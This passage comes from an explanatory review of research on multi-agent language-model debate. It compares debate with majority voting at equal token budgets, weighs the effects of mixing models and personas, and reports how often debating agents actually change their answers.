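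Zhang and colleagues looked at individual questions and found that three methods, ChatEval, AgentVerse and the one by Liang and colleagues, corrected many wrong answers but also overturned many right ones. The other two methods did less of both. In one debate, three agents had to name the feeling of having fun. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". In the next round all three switched answers, so "laughter" became the majority answer although no agent had found a fault in either one.

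### Right answers lost along the way

Comparing debate with a vote doesn't show whether debate's problems come from the other agents' arguments or from asking agents to revise at all. *The Cost of Consensus* separates these two causes. Ten copies of a small model answered each question, revised their answers twice and then voted. In the debate condition, each agent read its nine peers' responses. In a second condition, it read reasoning about unrelated problems, and in a third, it saw only its own previous answer.

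The hard arithmetic questions are school problems with unusually large numbers, and the hard exam questions cover subjects such as college physics and accounting. The last two columns show how often agents abandoned a right answer or corrected a wrong one from one round of debate to the next. All figures are percentages.

| Questions and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revision alone | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
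|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 6.9 | 18.8 |
| Arithmetic, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 70.0 | 10.7 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| Exams, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 12.9 | 18.9 |
| Exams, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 14.8 | 17.7 |
| Exams, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 21.4 | 15.8 |

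Debate never did better than revision alone, and in four of the six rows it did significantly worse than the best alternative. In five rows, agents gained more from reasoning about a different problem than from their peers' reasoning, though that may be because it showed them a good way to lay out a calculation. The large gains over "one answer" don't show that revision works, because every other column also includes a vote among ten agents.

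A formula from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a study of how to compare multi-agent systems fairly, helps in reading the last two columns. Suppose a share *p* of agents is right, and in each round they correct a share *c* of wrong answers and abandon a share *a* of right ones. The group gains (1 − *p*)*c* and loses *pa*, so average accuracy rises only while

*p* < *c* / (*c* + *a*)

For Qwen on arithmetic, this threshold is 18.8/(18.8 + 6.9), or 73 percent. Single Qwen answers were right 25.6 percent of the time, far below the threshold, so discussion could help a lot. For Ministral on arithmetic, the threshold is 13 percent and the agents started at about 25 percent, so the formula predicts a decline, and accuracy did fall. Neither case fits the count model, in which gains and losses cancel. But an improvement during debate isn't enough to make debate worthwhile, since the Qwen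 team did even better when its members revised alone. The formula also assumes the same rates for easy and hard questions, which is unlikely.

When ten Ministral agents answered arithmetic questions, at least one was right on 53.0 percent of them, but the team's final answer was right on only 20.7 percent. *The Cost of Consensus* calls this 32.3-point difference the *oracle gap* and attributes such gaps mainly to agents copying the majority. That explanation fits poorly here, because Ministral had the largest gap but adopted the majority answer least often, 26.5 percent of the time. Any vote also discards some right answers, so the gap alone doesn't measure how much harm discussion did.

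Debate also used two to three and a half times as many tokens as revision alone. For Qwen on arithmetic, debate used 18,240 tokens per problem, compared with 5,396 for revision alone. The agents wrote about the same amount in both conditions, and nearly all of the extra tokens came from reading one another's responses.

These results are evidence against unguided debate among copies of small models, but they may understate how much an argument can influence other agents. To save space, the experiment cut each peer's reasoning to about 140 tokens, which could easily remove the step that would have changed another agent's answer.

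### Debate at an equal token budget

Matching tokens is a stricter test than matching answers, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how many independent answers cost the same as a debate. For *K* agents and *T* rounds, where each agent reads only the previous round, the number is:

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

The first term counts the answers the agents write. The second counts the peer messages they read, and *r* is the fraction of an independent answer's tokens that the agent writes (the rest are the question it reads). If the question is as long as the answer, *r* is one half. Three agents debating for three rounds then use as many tokens as 9 + 6 = 15 independent answers. If agents are right 60 percent of the time on a two-answer question, a vote among 15 is right 78.7 percent of the time, a considerably harder standard than the 73.3 percent for a vote among nine.

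Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also compared debate with voting at equal token use, using five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, three rounds and 250 difficult exam questions. Debate was right 56.7 percent of the time and voting 58.1 percent. The difference could easily be due to chance, as the 95 percent interval runs from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 in favour of debate. But debate used 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 answers used 13,982. After debate, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer on 16.4 percent of questions, compared with 2.4 percent for five independent answers.

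This experiment also tested whether the arguments mattered by replacing the real messages with ones about other questions. Accuracy was only 1.7 points lower, at 55.0 percent. Like the result with unrelated reasoning in *The Cost of Consensus*, this suggests that small models get little from what their peers write.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed nine published studies, including those of Choi and Zhang. Multi-agent systems beat a single answer in 123 comparisons for which the studies also reported a vote among independent answers. In 53 of these, the multi-agent system did not beat the vote. Across all 474 comparisons with a vote or an alternative on a similar budget, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average and did not come out ahead in 74 percent. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures don't measure how often debate fails in general.

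The extra tokens could also go to one agent that thinks for longer. Tran and Kiela (2026) compared this approach with multi-agent systems in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, using questions that require combining several facts. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's count, the multi-agent systems scored 0.7 points lower on average with the same number of thinking tokens, which is closer to a tie than the title suggests.

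Voting is clearly the wrong tool when each agent has only part of the evidence and that part points to the wrong answer, because a larger vote just makes the wrong answer more certain. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built such a task, in which five agents had to choose among four candidates. A vote among 30 answers was right 1.0 percent of the time, and debate was right 18.2 percent of the time with nearly the same amount of compute. Debate still did worse than guessing, which would score 25 percent, and worse than agents given messages about other problems, which scored 24.8 percent. A single agent with all the evidence scored 92.5 percent. All five agents mentioned all of their private evidence on only 6 percent of questions.

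### Replies: confidence and larger budgets

Supporters of debate can accept the martingale result but change the assumption behind it. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* does this with confidence scores, which make a confident answer add more to the count than a hesitant one. Suppose agents are more confident when right, so that each right answer an agent reads adds 1 and each wrong answer adds one half. The expected belief of the earlier agent, with counts of 6 and 4, then rises from 60 to 62.7 percent in one round and keeps rising in later rounds. If agents were more confident when wrong, the same rule would lower their accuracy.

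Language models are often overconfident, so the experimenters trained theirs to give better confidence scores and to use the scores of others. These are averages over six benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | Vote among five | Ordinary debate | Debate with trained confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 | 70.3 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5 | 66.7 | 70.9 |

Adding confidence lets debate narrowly beat voting, which it otherwise loses to. However, the winning debates used models trained on four of the six benchmarks, while the vote used untrained models. Each debate also produced 25 answers, from five agents over five rounds, while the vote counted only five. A fairer comparison is with debate between models trained to pick the best answer without the confidence reward. When both groups started from deliberately varied opening answers, the confidence-trained models did better by 2.0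 points on Qwen and 0.9 on Llama. So calibrated confidence probably helps, but these results don't show that debate with it beats a vote using the same amount of compute.

The other proposal in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* is to vary the opening answers. The system samples ten answers and starts the debate with five that differ as much as possible. This raised the share of questions with at least one right opening answer from 79 to 91 percent for Qwen and from 74 to 90 percent for Llama. Without any training or change to the discussion itself, it put debate about one point ahead of the five-answer vote for both models, though that vote again had fewer answers to work with.

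The most direct challenge to the voting explanation comes from *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026). The study varied the number of agents, rounds and samples, and plotted accuracy against estimated computing time, including time spent reading. Besides debate, it tested *mixture-of-agents*, in which several agents write answers, a new layer of agents reads and combines them, and a final agent writes the last version. On 1,000 exam questions with Llama 3.1 70B, a single answer was right 64.3 percent of the time. With up to about 20 times as much computing time, the best results were 68.7 percent for self-consistency, 70.0 for debate and 71.4 for mixture-of-agents.

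Self-consistency stopped improving after about ten samples, so exchanging answers was worthwhile over a range of larger compute budgets. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend self-consistency when the budget is at most three times the computation needed for a single answer. Their best debate had four agents and two rounds, and further rounds didn't reliably help. Extra computation was most useful on hard questions, where accuracy rose from 8.4 to 17.4 percent, but these figures are averages across all the methods, including self-consistency, so they aren't evidence for discussion in particular.

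Debate's 1.3-point lead is smaller than the margin of error on each score, which is about 3 points. Wunderlich and colleagues also chose each method's best setting using the same questions on which they reported its score. This favours debate and mixture-of-agents, which have more settings. Mixture-of-agents' 2.7-point lead is more promising, but it may depend on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found a two-layer version 7.2 points worse than voting with the same number of tokens. Wunderlich and colleagues didn't test reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer and might judge a peer's argument better.

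## Whether different models or different personas make a group more accurate

The main argument for building groups from agents that differ is that a group can correct a mistake only if some of its members don't make it. If every agent misreads the question in the same way, neither a vote nor a discussion is likely to help.

Suppose two models answer two-choice questions, half about arithmetic and half about history. Model X is right 80 percent of the time on arithmetic and 40 percent on history. Model Y has the opposite strengths, so both are right 60 percent of the time overall. A majority vote among nine answers from X is right on 98 percent of the arithmetic questions but only 27 percent of the history questions, or 62 percent overall. If Y supplies four of the nine answers, the vote is right 75 percent of the time overall.

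The mixed group does better even though its members are individually no more accurate and don't discuss their answers. So if a mixed group beats copies of one model in a debate, the debate may not be the reason. Finding out requires comparing debate with a vote among the same models.

A persona changes only an agent's instructions. The careful accountant and the impatient shopkeeper from the coat example share an underlying model, so both would lack any fact it never learned, though the accountant's instructions might make it check its sums more often. Another model was trained differently, so it can have learned different facts and can behave differently, for example by starting with another method. The models differ only partly, since developers train on much of the same public text.

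### Groups of different models

In *ReConcile*, Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023) had ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2 debate for up to three rounds. Each agent gave an answer, an explanation and a confidence score. Each also saw human explanations that had corrected its peers' mistakes on other questions, as examples of what might persuade them. The final vote was weighted by confidence, so an agent that reported complete confidence counted ten times as much as one that reported 0.6 or less.

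On 100 yes-or-no questions that require several reasoning steps, the mixed group scored 79.0 percent, while three copies of ChatGPT following the same procedure scored 72.2 percent. The mixed group's explanations also differed slightly more from one another. Their average similarity was 0.87, compared with 0.91 for the copies, on a scale where 1 means identical.

The 6.8-point gap probably overstates the value of variety, because the mixed group also had stronger members. On these questions, ChatGPT alone scored 67.3 percent, Bard 69.3 and Claude 2 73.7. Chen and colleagues do not report testing their full procedure with three copies of Claude 2.

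Discussion may also have helped, since the mixed group's vote rose from 74.3 percent on the opening answers to 79.0 percent after two rounds. By then the agents had written nine answers, and the study's only nine-answer vote used ChatGPT alone, scoring 74.7 percent. That comparison is especially weak on questions about dates, where the mixed group scored 86.7 percent and the ChatGPT vote 70.3 percent, because a single answer from Claude 2 scored 78.7 percent.

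Zhang and colleagues tested five debate methods and found that a single agent usually outperformed them, but debate improved when they mixed models. Their variant, Heter-MAD, randomly picks GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B each time an agent writes, so an agent can write its first answer with one model and revise it with the other. The table gives average accuracy over nine benchmarks, in percent.

| Debate method | GPT-4o mini only | Llama only | Average of the two | Mixed |
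|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 74.3 | 69.9 | 72.1 | 76.7 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| ChatEval | 74.8 | 69.6 | 72.2 | 75.1 |
| AgentVerse | 75.7 | 68.4 | 72.1 | 74.0 |

Mixing models helped every method when Zhang and colleagues compared the mixed groups with the average of the two same-model groups. Compared with the better of the two, mixing gains only 2.4 points for Du and colleagues' method, 2.3 for Exchange-of-Thought and 0.3 for ChatEval, and AgentVerse loses 1.7. GPT-4o mini alone, told to think step by step, averaged 77.0 percent on the same benchmarks, slightly more than any of the mixed debates. However, as in the same-model tests, the best mixed group ran without that instruction.

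The mixed groups gained mainly on questions that one model's group got right and the other's got wrong. A vote over both models' answers might have gotten many of the same questions right, but Zhang and colleagues didn't run one.

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, tested different groups of agents on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth; knaves, who always lie; and spies, who may do either. The agents have to work out each character's role from the characters' statements. Each agent first proposes a role for every character. The group then discusses one character at a time, and each agent may revise its proposal. A majority vote settles each role at the end.

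Three different strong models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano) did somewhat better than three copies of GPT-5 nano. Wu and colleagues call the gains from diversity "modest" and found that the strength of the models mattered more. Like *ReConcile*, the study compared the mixed group with copies of only one of its members, so part of the gain may come from the other two models being stronger.

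Early disagreement may help groups, though the evidence is only a correlation. In a regression over 745 games, the share of roles that groups had right at the end was 8.5 percentage points higher when the opening proposals had no clear majority, after accounting for puzzle size, opening accuracy and other factors.

Variety helps less if agents give in to the majority. In the puzzles, agents that began a discussion in a correct majority ended it with the correct answer more than 97 percent of the time. When they began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents ended up correct 34.4 percent of the time, GPT-5 mini agents 30.0 percent, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents only 3.6 percent in one of their groups. These corrections were uncommon, but they had the strongest positive association with a group's final accuracy.

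Debate raised the share of four-character puzzles solved from 17.3 to 69.3 percent, a far larger gain than in most debate experiments. However, each agent wrote about ten responses per puzzle, and Wu and colleagues compared the result with the agents' opening proposals rather than with a vote among the same number of responses written without debate. GPT-5, a stronger model than most of the debaters, also broke ties in the final vote. Tie-breaking can't account for most of the gain, since individual agents' average accuracy rose from 35.3 to 77.1 percent.

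Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) describe the same pressure to conform in *Group Perspective Matters*. They call it "blind conformity" when a minority abandons its own reasoning to join the majority, and they train a controller to decide which peers each agent should read. Wynn and colleagues (2025) found that debate can even lower accuracy in groups that mix stronger and weaker agents.

### When a better model beats a more varied group

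Adding a different model to a group often means adding a worse one. Experiments with mixture-of-agents, which *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) introduced, show clearly how this can hurt accuracy, because the agents don't debate. The group's accuracy depends on the agents' answers and on how well one model can merge them.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether merging answers from different models works better than merging several answers from one model. A GPT-4-based judge compared the merged answers with GPT-4's own answers to a set of real-world instructions. Merging one answer from each of six models won 59.1 percent of the comparisons, while merging six answers from the strongest of them, WizardLM-2, won 65.7 percent. The same model merged the answers in both cases. On their own, the six models won 37.3 percent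 on average and WizardLM-2 won 53.1 percent, so the answers in the mixed pool were much worse on average.

The 2024 paper also reported a test that drew every answer from one model, but the result was different. Li and colleagues suspect that this test used a weaker model.

To find out how much variety matters when quality doesn't change, Li and colleagues built more than 70 pools for three kinds of question. They varied the models and the *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. They then fitted this equation for each kind of question:

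accuracy = *α* × quality + *β* × diversity + *γ*

Here quality is the average accuracy of the six sources, and diversity is roughly the number of distinct answers in the pool. Both are standardized, so *α* and *β* give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the corresponding measure rises by one standard deviation.

| Questions | Effect of quality (*α*) | Effect of diversity (*β*) |
|---|---|---|
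| Exam questions | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Predicting what code does | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Competition mathematics | 4.7 | 2.8 |

Quality and variety both have positive effects everywhere, so variety helps when quality is held constant. But a weaker model that adds variety also lowers quality, and quality has the larger effect.

Results for models of similar strength are less clear. Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B each scored about 66 percent on exam questions. Merging three answers from each gave 70.7 percent, between the 69.0 for six Qwen answers and the 71.3 for six Llama answers. In another test, adding Llama after 30 Qwen answers raised accuracy by around 2 points, while adding a weaker coding model lowered it by more than 1.5.

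Mixing should help most when a set of questions covers several subjects and each model is best at one of them, as in the example with models X and Y. Li and colleagues built such a set from the three kinds of question above, using a general model, a coding model and a mathematics model. Six answers from the best all-round model averaged 59.7 percent. Only two of 13 mixtures did better, and the best reached 60.0 percent. Six answers from the right specialist for each kind of question averaged 62.7 percent, but this requires knowing in advance which model suits which kind.

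### Debate against a vote by the same agents

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether different models can learn from one another in a debate, which merging answers doesn't test. They compared debate with voting at the same budget, starting with groups of three copies of the same model and repeating the experiment for each of 23 small open models. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The last column is for agents with three very different personas.

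| Questions | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| School mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| Exam questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 | 81.9 |

Debate scored 4 points higher than a single answer and 0.4 points lower than voting. Debate and voting differed clearly only on commonsense questions, where voting scored 2.3 points higher. This is close to what Choi and colleagues' martingale result predicts for copies of one model.

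Ferreira and colleagues then sorted 19 models into strong, middling and weak, and built 80 groups of three different models, with eight groups for every combination of levels. No group contained two models of the same generation from the same developer. The matching vote used three answers from each member.

| Members | Debate | Vote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong | 93.7 | 93.2 | +0.4 |
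| One strong, one middling, one weak | 90.6 | 90.9 | −0.3 |
| Three middling | 87.0 | 88.2 | −1.2 |
| One middling, two weak | 80.8 | 83.7 | −2.9 |
| Three weak | 75.6 | 76.7 | −1.1 |
| All 80 groups | 88.4 | 89.4 | −1.0 |

Across all 80 groups, debate scored an average of 1.04 points lower than voting, with a 95 percent interval from 0.52 to 1.61. The median difference was zero, and debate scored higher in 83 of the 320 pairings of group and question set. When the votes of more accurate members counted for more, voting's lead grew to 1.35 points.

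Each set had only 100 questions, and every group answered the same ones. The interval therefore accounts for differences between groups but not for an unlucky choice of questions. A second set gave a deficit of 0.93 points, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the overall result.

In larger groups, with five agents running on four different models, debate was about as accurate as a vote among 15 answers from the same group. When the fifth agent was a copy of the weakest member, debate scored 2.8 points higher than voting on exam questions. This was the only clear advantage for debate in the 20 comparisons of group type and question set, and one such result could easily arise by chance.

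Mixed groups did have one advantage in discussion. They overturned a wrong opening majority 63.7 percent of the time, compared with 42.9 percent for same-model groups. The argument for diversity predicts this, since a different model is less likely to share the majority's mistake. But these figures don't count the correct majorities that discussion overturned. Suppose the opening vote is wrong on 15 of 100 questions. Correcting 64 percent of those gains about 10 right answers, but if discussion also overturns 8 percent of the 85 right answers, the group loses about 7, for a net gain of about 3.

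Individual agents lost right answers in this way too. Across the debates, discussion helped on balance, changing an agent's answer from wrong to right in 7.6 percent of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0 percent. In ten mixed groups studied round by round, accuracy rose from 84.6 percent in the opening vote to 87.2 percent after one exchange, then stayed about the same through round five. A vote among nine replaces the discussion with six extra answers, which also correct many wrong majorities that formed by chance among the first three.

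Mixing models was still useful for voting. In 19 cases, a debate among weak or middling models beat its best member's single answer by at least 10 points. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points for debate and 16.4 for the matching vote. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend pooling votes from different small models without debate. However, the best member had only one attempt, so their comparison doesn't show that the pool beats nine answers from that member.

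### When a debate no longer fits in the context window

A technical fault initially made debate look worse in the comparison with voting. A model's *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, including what it reads and what it writes. Debate fills the window quickly because each agent reads its peers' responses in every round, and some reasoning models write tens of thousands of tokens per turn. If the transcript leaves no room for an answer, the model returns an empty response, which the scoring program counts as wrong.

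This affected five of the 23 models, which ran with windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. When seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B debated, 93 to 100 percent of their final responses were empty on three of the tasks. On one set of graduate-level science questions, the same model's debate accuracy was 24 percent with a window of about 16,000 tokens and 82 percent with 131,000.

In same-model groups of three, five and seven agents, debate at first scored 1.84 points lower than voting. Almost all of this gap arose because some agents had no room to write their answers. When Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected debates with the larger window, the gap fell to 0.06 points.

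A similar fault favoured debate on the graduate-level science questions. The software had limited eight reasoning models to about 4,000 tokens of reasoning, which cut off many independent answers before they reached a conclusion. The limit affected debate less because models could build on their peers' finished answers in later rounds. Debate led by 3.2 points with the limit and trailed by 0.6 without it. Small differences between debate and voting in other studies could have similar causes if the experimenters didn't check for empty or unfinished answers.

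### Whether personas help

The best-known early evidence for personas comes from *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It had agents, each with a persona meant to bring a different perspective, decide which of two chatbots had better answered each of 80 open-ended questions, and compared their verdicts with those of human raters. A single ChatGPT agent agreed with the human majority 53.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.0 percent for two debating agents with different personas. With GPT-4, the figures were 61.3 and 63.8 percent.

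When both ChatGPT agents had the same role description, debate was no longer much better than a single agent. Chan and colleagues conclude that different personas are essential, but the evidence is thin because the improvements were five questions out of 80 for ChatGPT and two for GPT-4. They also set the sampling temperature to zero, which removes almost all randomness, so agents with identical instructions were unlikely to disagree. Ordinary random sampling might have produced the missing variety. Personas may also suit this task unusually well, since people who judge writing can reasonably care about different things.

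Ferreira and colleagues tested personas on questions with definite answers, and there they did harm. In groups of three, very different personas lowered average accuracy from 84.4 to 81.9 percent. Either the differences between the personas or the use of personas at all could have caused the drop. To separate these explanations, Ferreira and colleagues built a ladder of persona groups, from nearly identical to as different as possible:

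1. They wrote 50 deliberately odd personas, including a Soviet-era bureaucrat, a dread pirate captain and a Zen master who speaks only in riddles and cryptic statements.
2. They fed each model the sentence "You are" followed by a persona, and recorded the list of numbers with which the model represents that sentence internally.
3. For each of the 19,600 possible groups of three, they measured how similar these lists were and combined the similarities into a diversity score.
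4. They ranked the groups by score and picked 11 rungs. Rung 0 is the least varied group, rung 10 is the most varied, and the nine between them are spread over the ranking.
5. Each of the 11 groups debated for three rounds, and Ferreira and colleagues compared its accuracy with that of the same model debating without personas.

The diversity score is the determinant of the table of similarities. If the three pairs of personas have similarities *a*, *b* and *c*, it equals

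*D* = 1 + 2*abc* − *a*² − *b*² − *c*²

The score is 0 for three identical personas (all similarities 1) and 1 for three completely unrelated ones (all similarities 0). It is 0.5 if every similarity is 0.5, but only 0.028 if every similarity is 0.9. Each model has its own ranking, since two personas that are similar in one model may differ in another.

Rung 0 did worst, though it should have done best if diversity caused the harm. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with debate without personas.

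| Questions | Nearly identical personas (rung 0) | Most varied personas (rung 10) |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | −4.3 | −2.7 |
| Exam questions | −4.2 | −1.3 |
| Commonsense questions | −7.3 | −4.4 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that following any persona uses some of the capacity small models need for the question, which they call a "persona tax". They think nearly identical personas do more harm because they push all three agents toward the same mistakes, which a vote can't remove. The length of the persona descriptions explains little of the harm.

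The first part of this account is more convincing than the second. If varied personas led to more varied mistakes, agents on higher rungs should have disagreed more in the opening round, but the rate of disagreement didn't change. The rungs also contain different personas, and the drop in accuracy from individual personas varied by 21 points, so rung 0 may have done badly because of which personas it contained rather than because they were alike. A smaller problem is that the agents with personas all ran at one sampling temperature, while those without ran at a range of temperatures. That range made no clear difference to votes among independent answers, so it probably didn't matter much here either.

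The effect of varied personas also differed widely between models. On arithmetic, they cut Ministral 3 8B's accuracy from 96 to 54 percent but raised Phi-4's from 66 to 93. More capable models tended to lose less accuracy. With Llama 4 Scout, the largest model tested, debate with varied personas beat the vote among nine answers, by 87 to 83 percent on exam questions and 91 to 89 on commonsense questions. This is one model on 200 questions, so it's weak evidence that larger models benefit from personas, but it suggests that personas may not make them less accurate.

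### How much the choice of baseline explains

The studies that favour diversity and those that don't mostly compared different things:

| Study | Varied group | Baseline | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Three models debating | Three copies of ChatGPT debating | +6.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two models mixed, Du and colleagues' method | Average of the two same-model debates | +4.6 |
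| Chan and colleagues | Two personas debating | One agent | +6.2 |
| Li and colleagues | Answers from six models, merged | Six answers from the best model, merged | −6.6 |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Three models debating | Vote among the same three models | −1.0 |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Three varied personas debating | The same debate without personas | −2.5 |

Studies of mixed models disagree mostly because they use different baselines. A mixed group can beat copies of its weaker or average member and still lose to a vote among its own members, so Chen and Zhang's results don't contradict Ferreira's. Li and colleagues' result fits both, since repeating the best model is a harder baseline to beat than repeating an average one. The main thing missing is a direct comparison, at equal cost, between a vote among different models and a vote among copies of the best one. Which is more accurate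 probably depends on how much the models differ in strength.

Baselines explain less of the disagreement over personas. Chan and Ferreira each compared agents that had different personas with agents that didn't, and got opposite results. But their tasks and personas also differed. Chan and colleagues chose perspectives that might help in judging text, while Ferreira and colleagues chose personas that were odd and unlike one another. A pirate captain has no obvious advantage on a school mathematics problem, so the persona tax may not apply to personas that suit the question. Ferreira and colleagues also used small models, so their result may not hold for stronger ones, which may be able to play a character without losing track of the problem.

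## Whether agents change their minds, and what makes them do so

A discussion can correct a mistake only if an agent gives up a wrong answer, and it does harm when an agent gives up a right one. Agents' comments on one another's arguments are a poor guide to whether they change their answers, since an agent can call a message an excellent point and still keep its answer. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) reports that agents' texts grow more similar, but that isn't enough to show that any agent changed its answer.

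Qian therefore takes five measurements of the same debates:

1. Expressed agreement: the label an agent gives its own reply, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" with the message it is answering.
2. Agreement in the text: the label a model judge gives that reply without seeing the agent's own label.
3. A changed answer: whether the agent picks a different option from the one it picked on its previous turn.
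4. A changed probability: how likely the model is to pick its earlier option again, or to endorse what it wrote earlier.
5. A changed final position: whether an agent's last answer differs from its opening answer.

An agent can change its reasons without changing its answer. In one debate, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and another running on Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, both completely disagreed that a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Terra labelled its reply "strongly agree" and accepted Inkling's conclusion, but it questioned whether university is the right choice for everybody and whether access to it is a basic right. Inkling conceded both points in a reply it labelled "leaning agree", and it rewrote its reasons but kept its answer.

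### Fifty opinion questions

Qian used 50 multiple-choice questions from international surveys, on subjects such as confidence in universities and whether Ukraine should join NATO. Because the questions have no correct answers, the results can show whether agents changed their answers but not whether they should have. The same-model groups ran on GPT-5.6 Terra alone, the same-family groups on GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, and the mixed-family groups on Terra, Inkling and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B.

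Each agent first answered alone, then exchanged replies with the others, either in pairs for four turns or in groups of three for five turns. On each turn, the speaking agent got one of three instructions. The friendly instruction was to seek common ground and concede when the other side had a point. The hostile instruction was to stress-test every position and agree only for a substantive reason. The neutral instruction added nothing to the basic prompt. The agent then wrote a reply, an agreement label, its current answer and a paragraph on its position, but the other agents saw only the reply.

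The table gives percentages. The last column combines the results Qian reports for each agent.

| Group | Strong agreement, friendly | Strong agreement, neutral | Strong agreement, hostile | Leaning disagreement, hostile | Final answer same as first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, same model | 92.3 | 87.3 | 16.7 | 12.0 | 94.6 |
| Pairs, same family | 81.0 | 69.7 | 19.3 | 23.0 | 92.2 |
| Pairs, mixed family | 70.7 | 66.7 | 9.7 | 43.7 | 94.5 |
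| Threes, same model | 96.3 | 92.4 | 14.0 | 8.4 | 95.8 |
| Threes, same family | 83.6 | 76.3 | 15.2 | 18.1 | 96.3 |
| Threes, mixed family | 70.7 | 64.7 | 9.5 | 38.5 | 96.6 |

A one-sentence instruction greatly changed how much agreement agents expressed but barely changed their final answers. Under hostile instructions, copies of one model mostly weakened their agreement to "leaning agree", while agents built on models from different families often leaned toward disagreement. Only 9 of 7,797 replies were marked "strongly disagree".

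The agents' labels match their written replies fairly well. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash judged a sample of the replies and gave the same label as the agent 82 to 92 percent of the time. When the labels differed, Gemini's most often showed more agreement than the agent's. It labeled 19 to 28 percent of "leaning agree" replies as strong agreement. Qian checked 50 of Gemini's labels by hand and agreed with 43.

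From one turn to the next, agents in pairs changed their answers 4.1 percent of the time in same-model groups, 5.2 percent in same-family groups and 4.8 percent in mixed-family groups. About half of these changes came from just 55 of the sampled turns, in which a peer leaned toward disagreement and the agent then strongly agreed with the objection. On those turns, the agent switched every time in the same-model and same-family groups, and 55 percent of the time in the mixed-family groups. When the agent kept disagreeing, it switched at most 3.1 percent of the time. The agent writes its agreement label and its new answer together, and strongly agreeing with an objection to its own answer is nearly the same as dropping that answer, so this pattern doesn't show that conceding causes a switch.

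### Small movements behind an unchanged answer

An agent might become less sure without switching. Qian checked for this in Qwen and Inkling, whose output probabilities can be inspected. Before a turn, the software prompted the model to answer with a single letter and recorded the probability of each option. Averaged over the later turns, the probability of the agent's existing choice rose from 92.1 to 95.5 percent for Qwen and from 96.3 to 96.9 percent for Inkling. After an objection from a peer, this probability rose by 3.0 points for Qwen and fell by 1.3 points for Inkling.

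These figures leave out each agent's first turn, when a much larger change occurred. Qwen gave its chosen option a probability of 45.9 percent when its input was only the question, and 93.0 percent once the input included its own opening answer. For Inkling, the probability rose from 77.7 to 98.7 percent. Qian attributes the jump to the mere act of stating an answer.

The other test measured how far an agent still endorsed the paragraph it had written earlier. The model rated that paragraph from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree), and Qian averaged the possible ratings by their probabilities:

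expected rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 7 × P(7)

A model that puts 80 percent on 7 and 20 percent on 6 therefore scores 6.8. Each model gave its rating once after reading its peer's real argument and once after reading a neutral sentence repeated to about the same length. When both agents leaned toward disagreement, Qwen's rating was 6.74 after the neutral text and 5.81 after the argument, while Inkling's only fell from 6.97 to 6.84. So Qwen did respond to the content of objections, but it endorsed its reasons a little less rather than dropping its conclusion.

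Agents that already agree have little reason to switch, and the high rates of strong agreement under neutral instructions suggest that many of Qian's agents agreed from the start. To test real opposition, Qian privately told one agent, at 300 points in the mixed-family debates, to oppose the message it was answering. The recipients pushed back, and the share leaning toward disagreement rose from 25.7 to 76.0 percent. Yet only 7.7 percent changed their answer, compared with 6.4 percent in the original debates. This is the study's best evidence that agents keep their answers when opposed, but the recipient could see the challenger's opening answer and earlier replies, so the opposition may have looked like an unexplained reversal.

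Qian thinks debate changes agents' minds so little because they all start with the same question and similar knowledge, so a peer rarely has anything new to say. In one debate, an agent did switch after its peer pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the agent hadn't considered. Qian recommends giving agents different information or tools, but didn't test whether this makes them more responsive.

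### Right answers that agents give up

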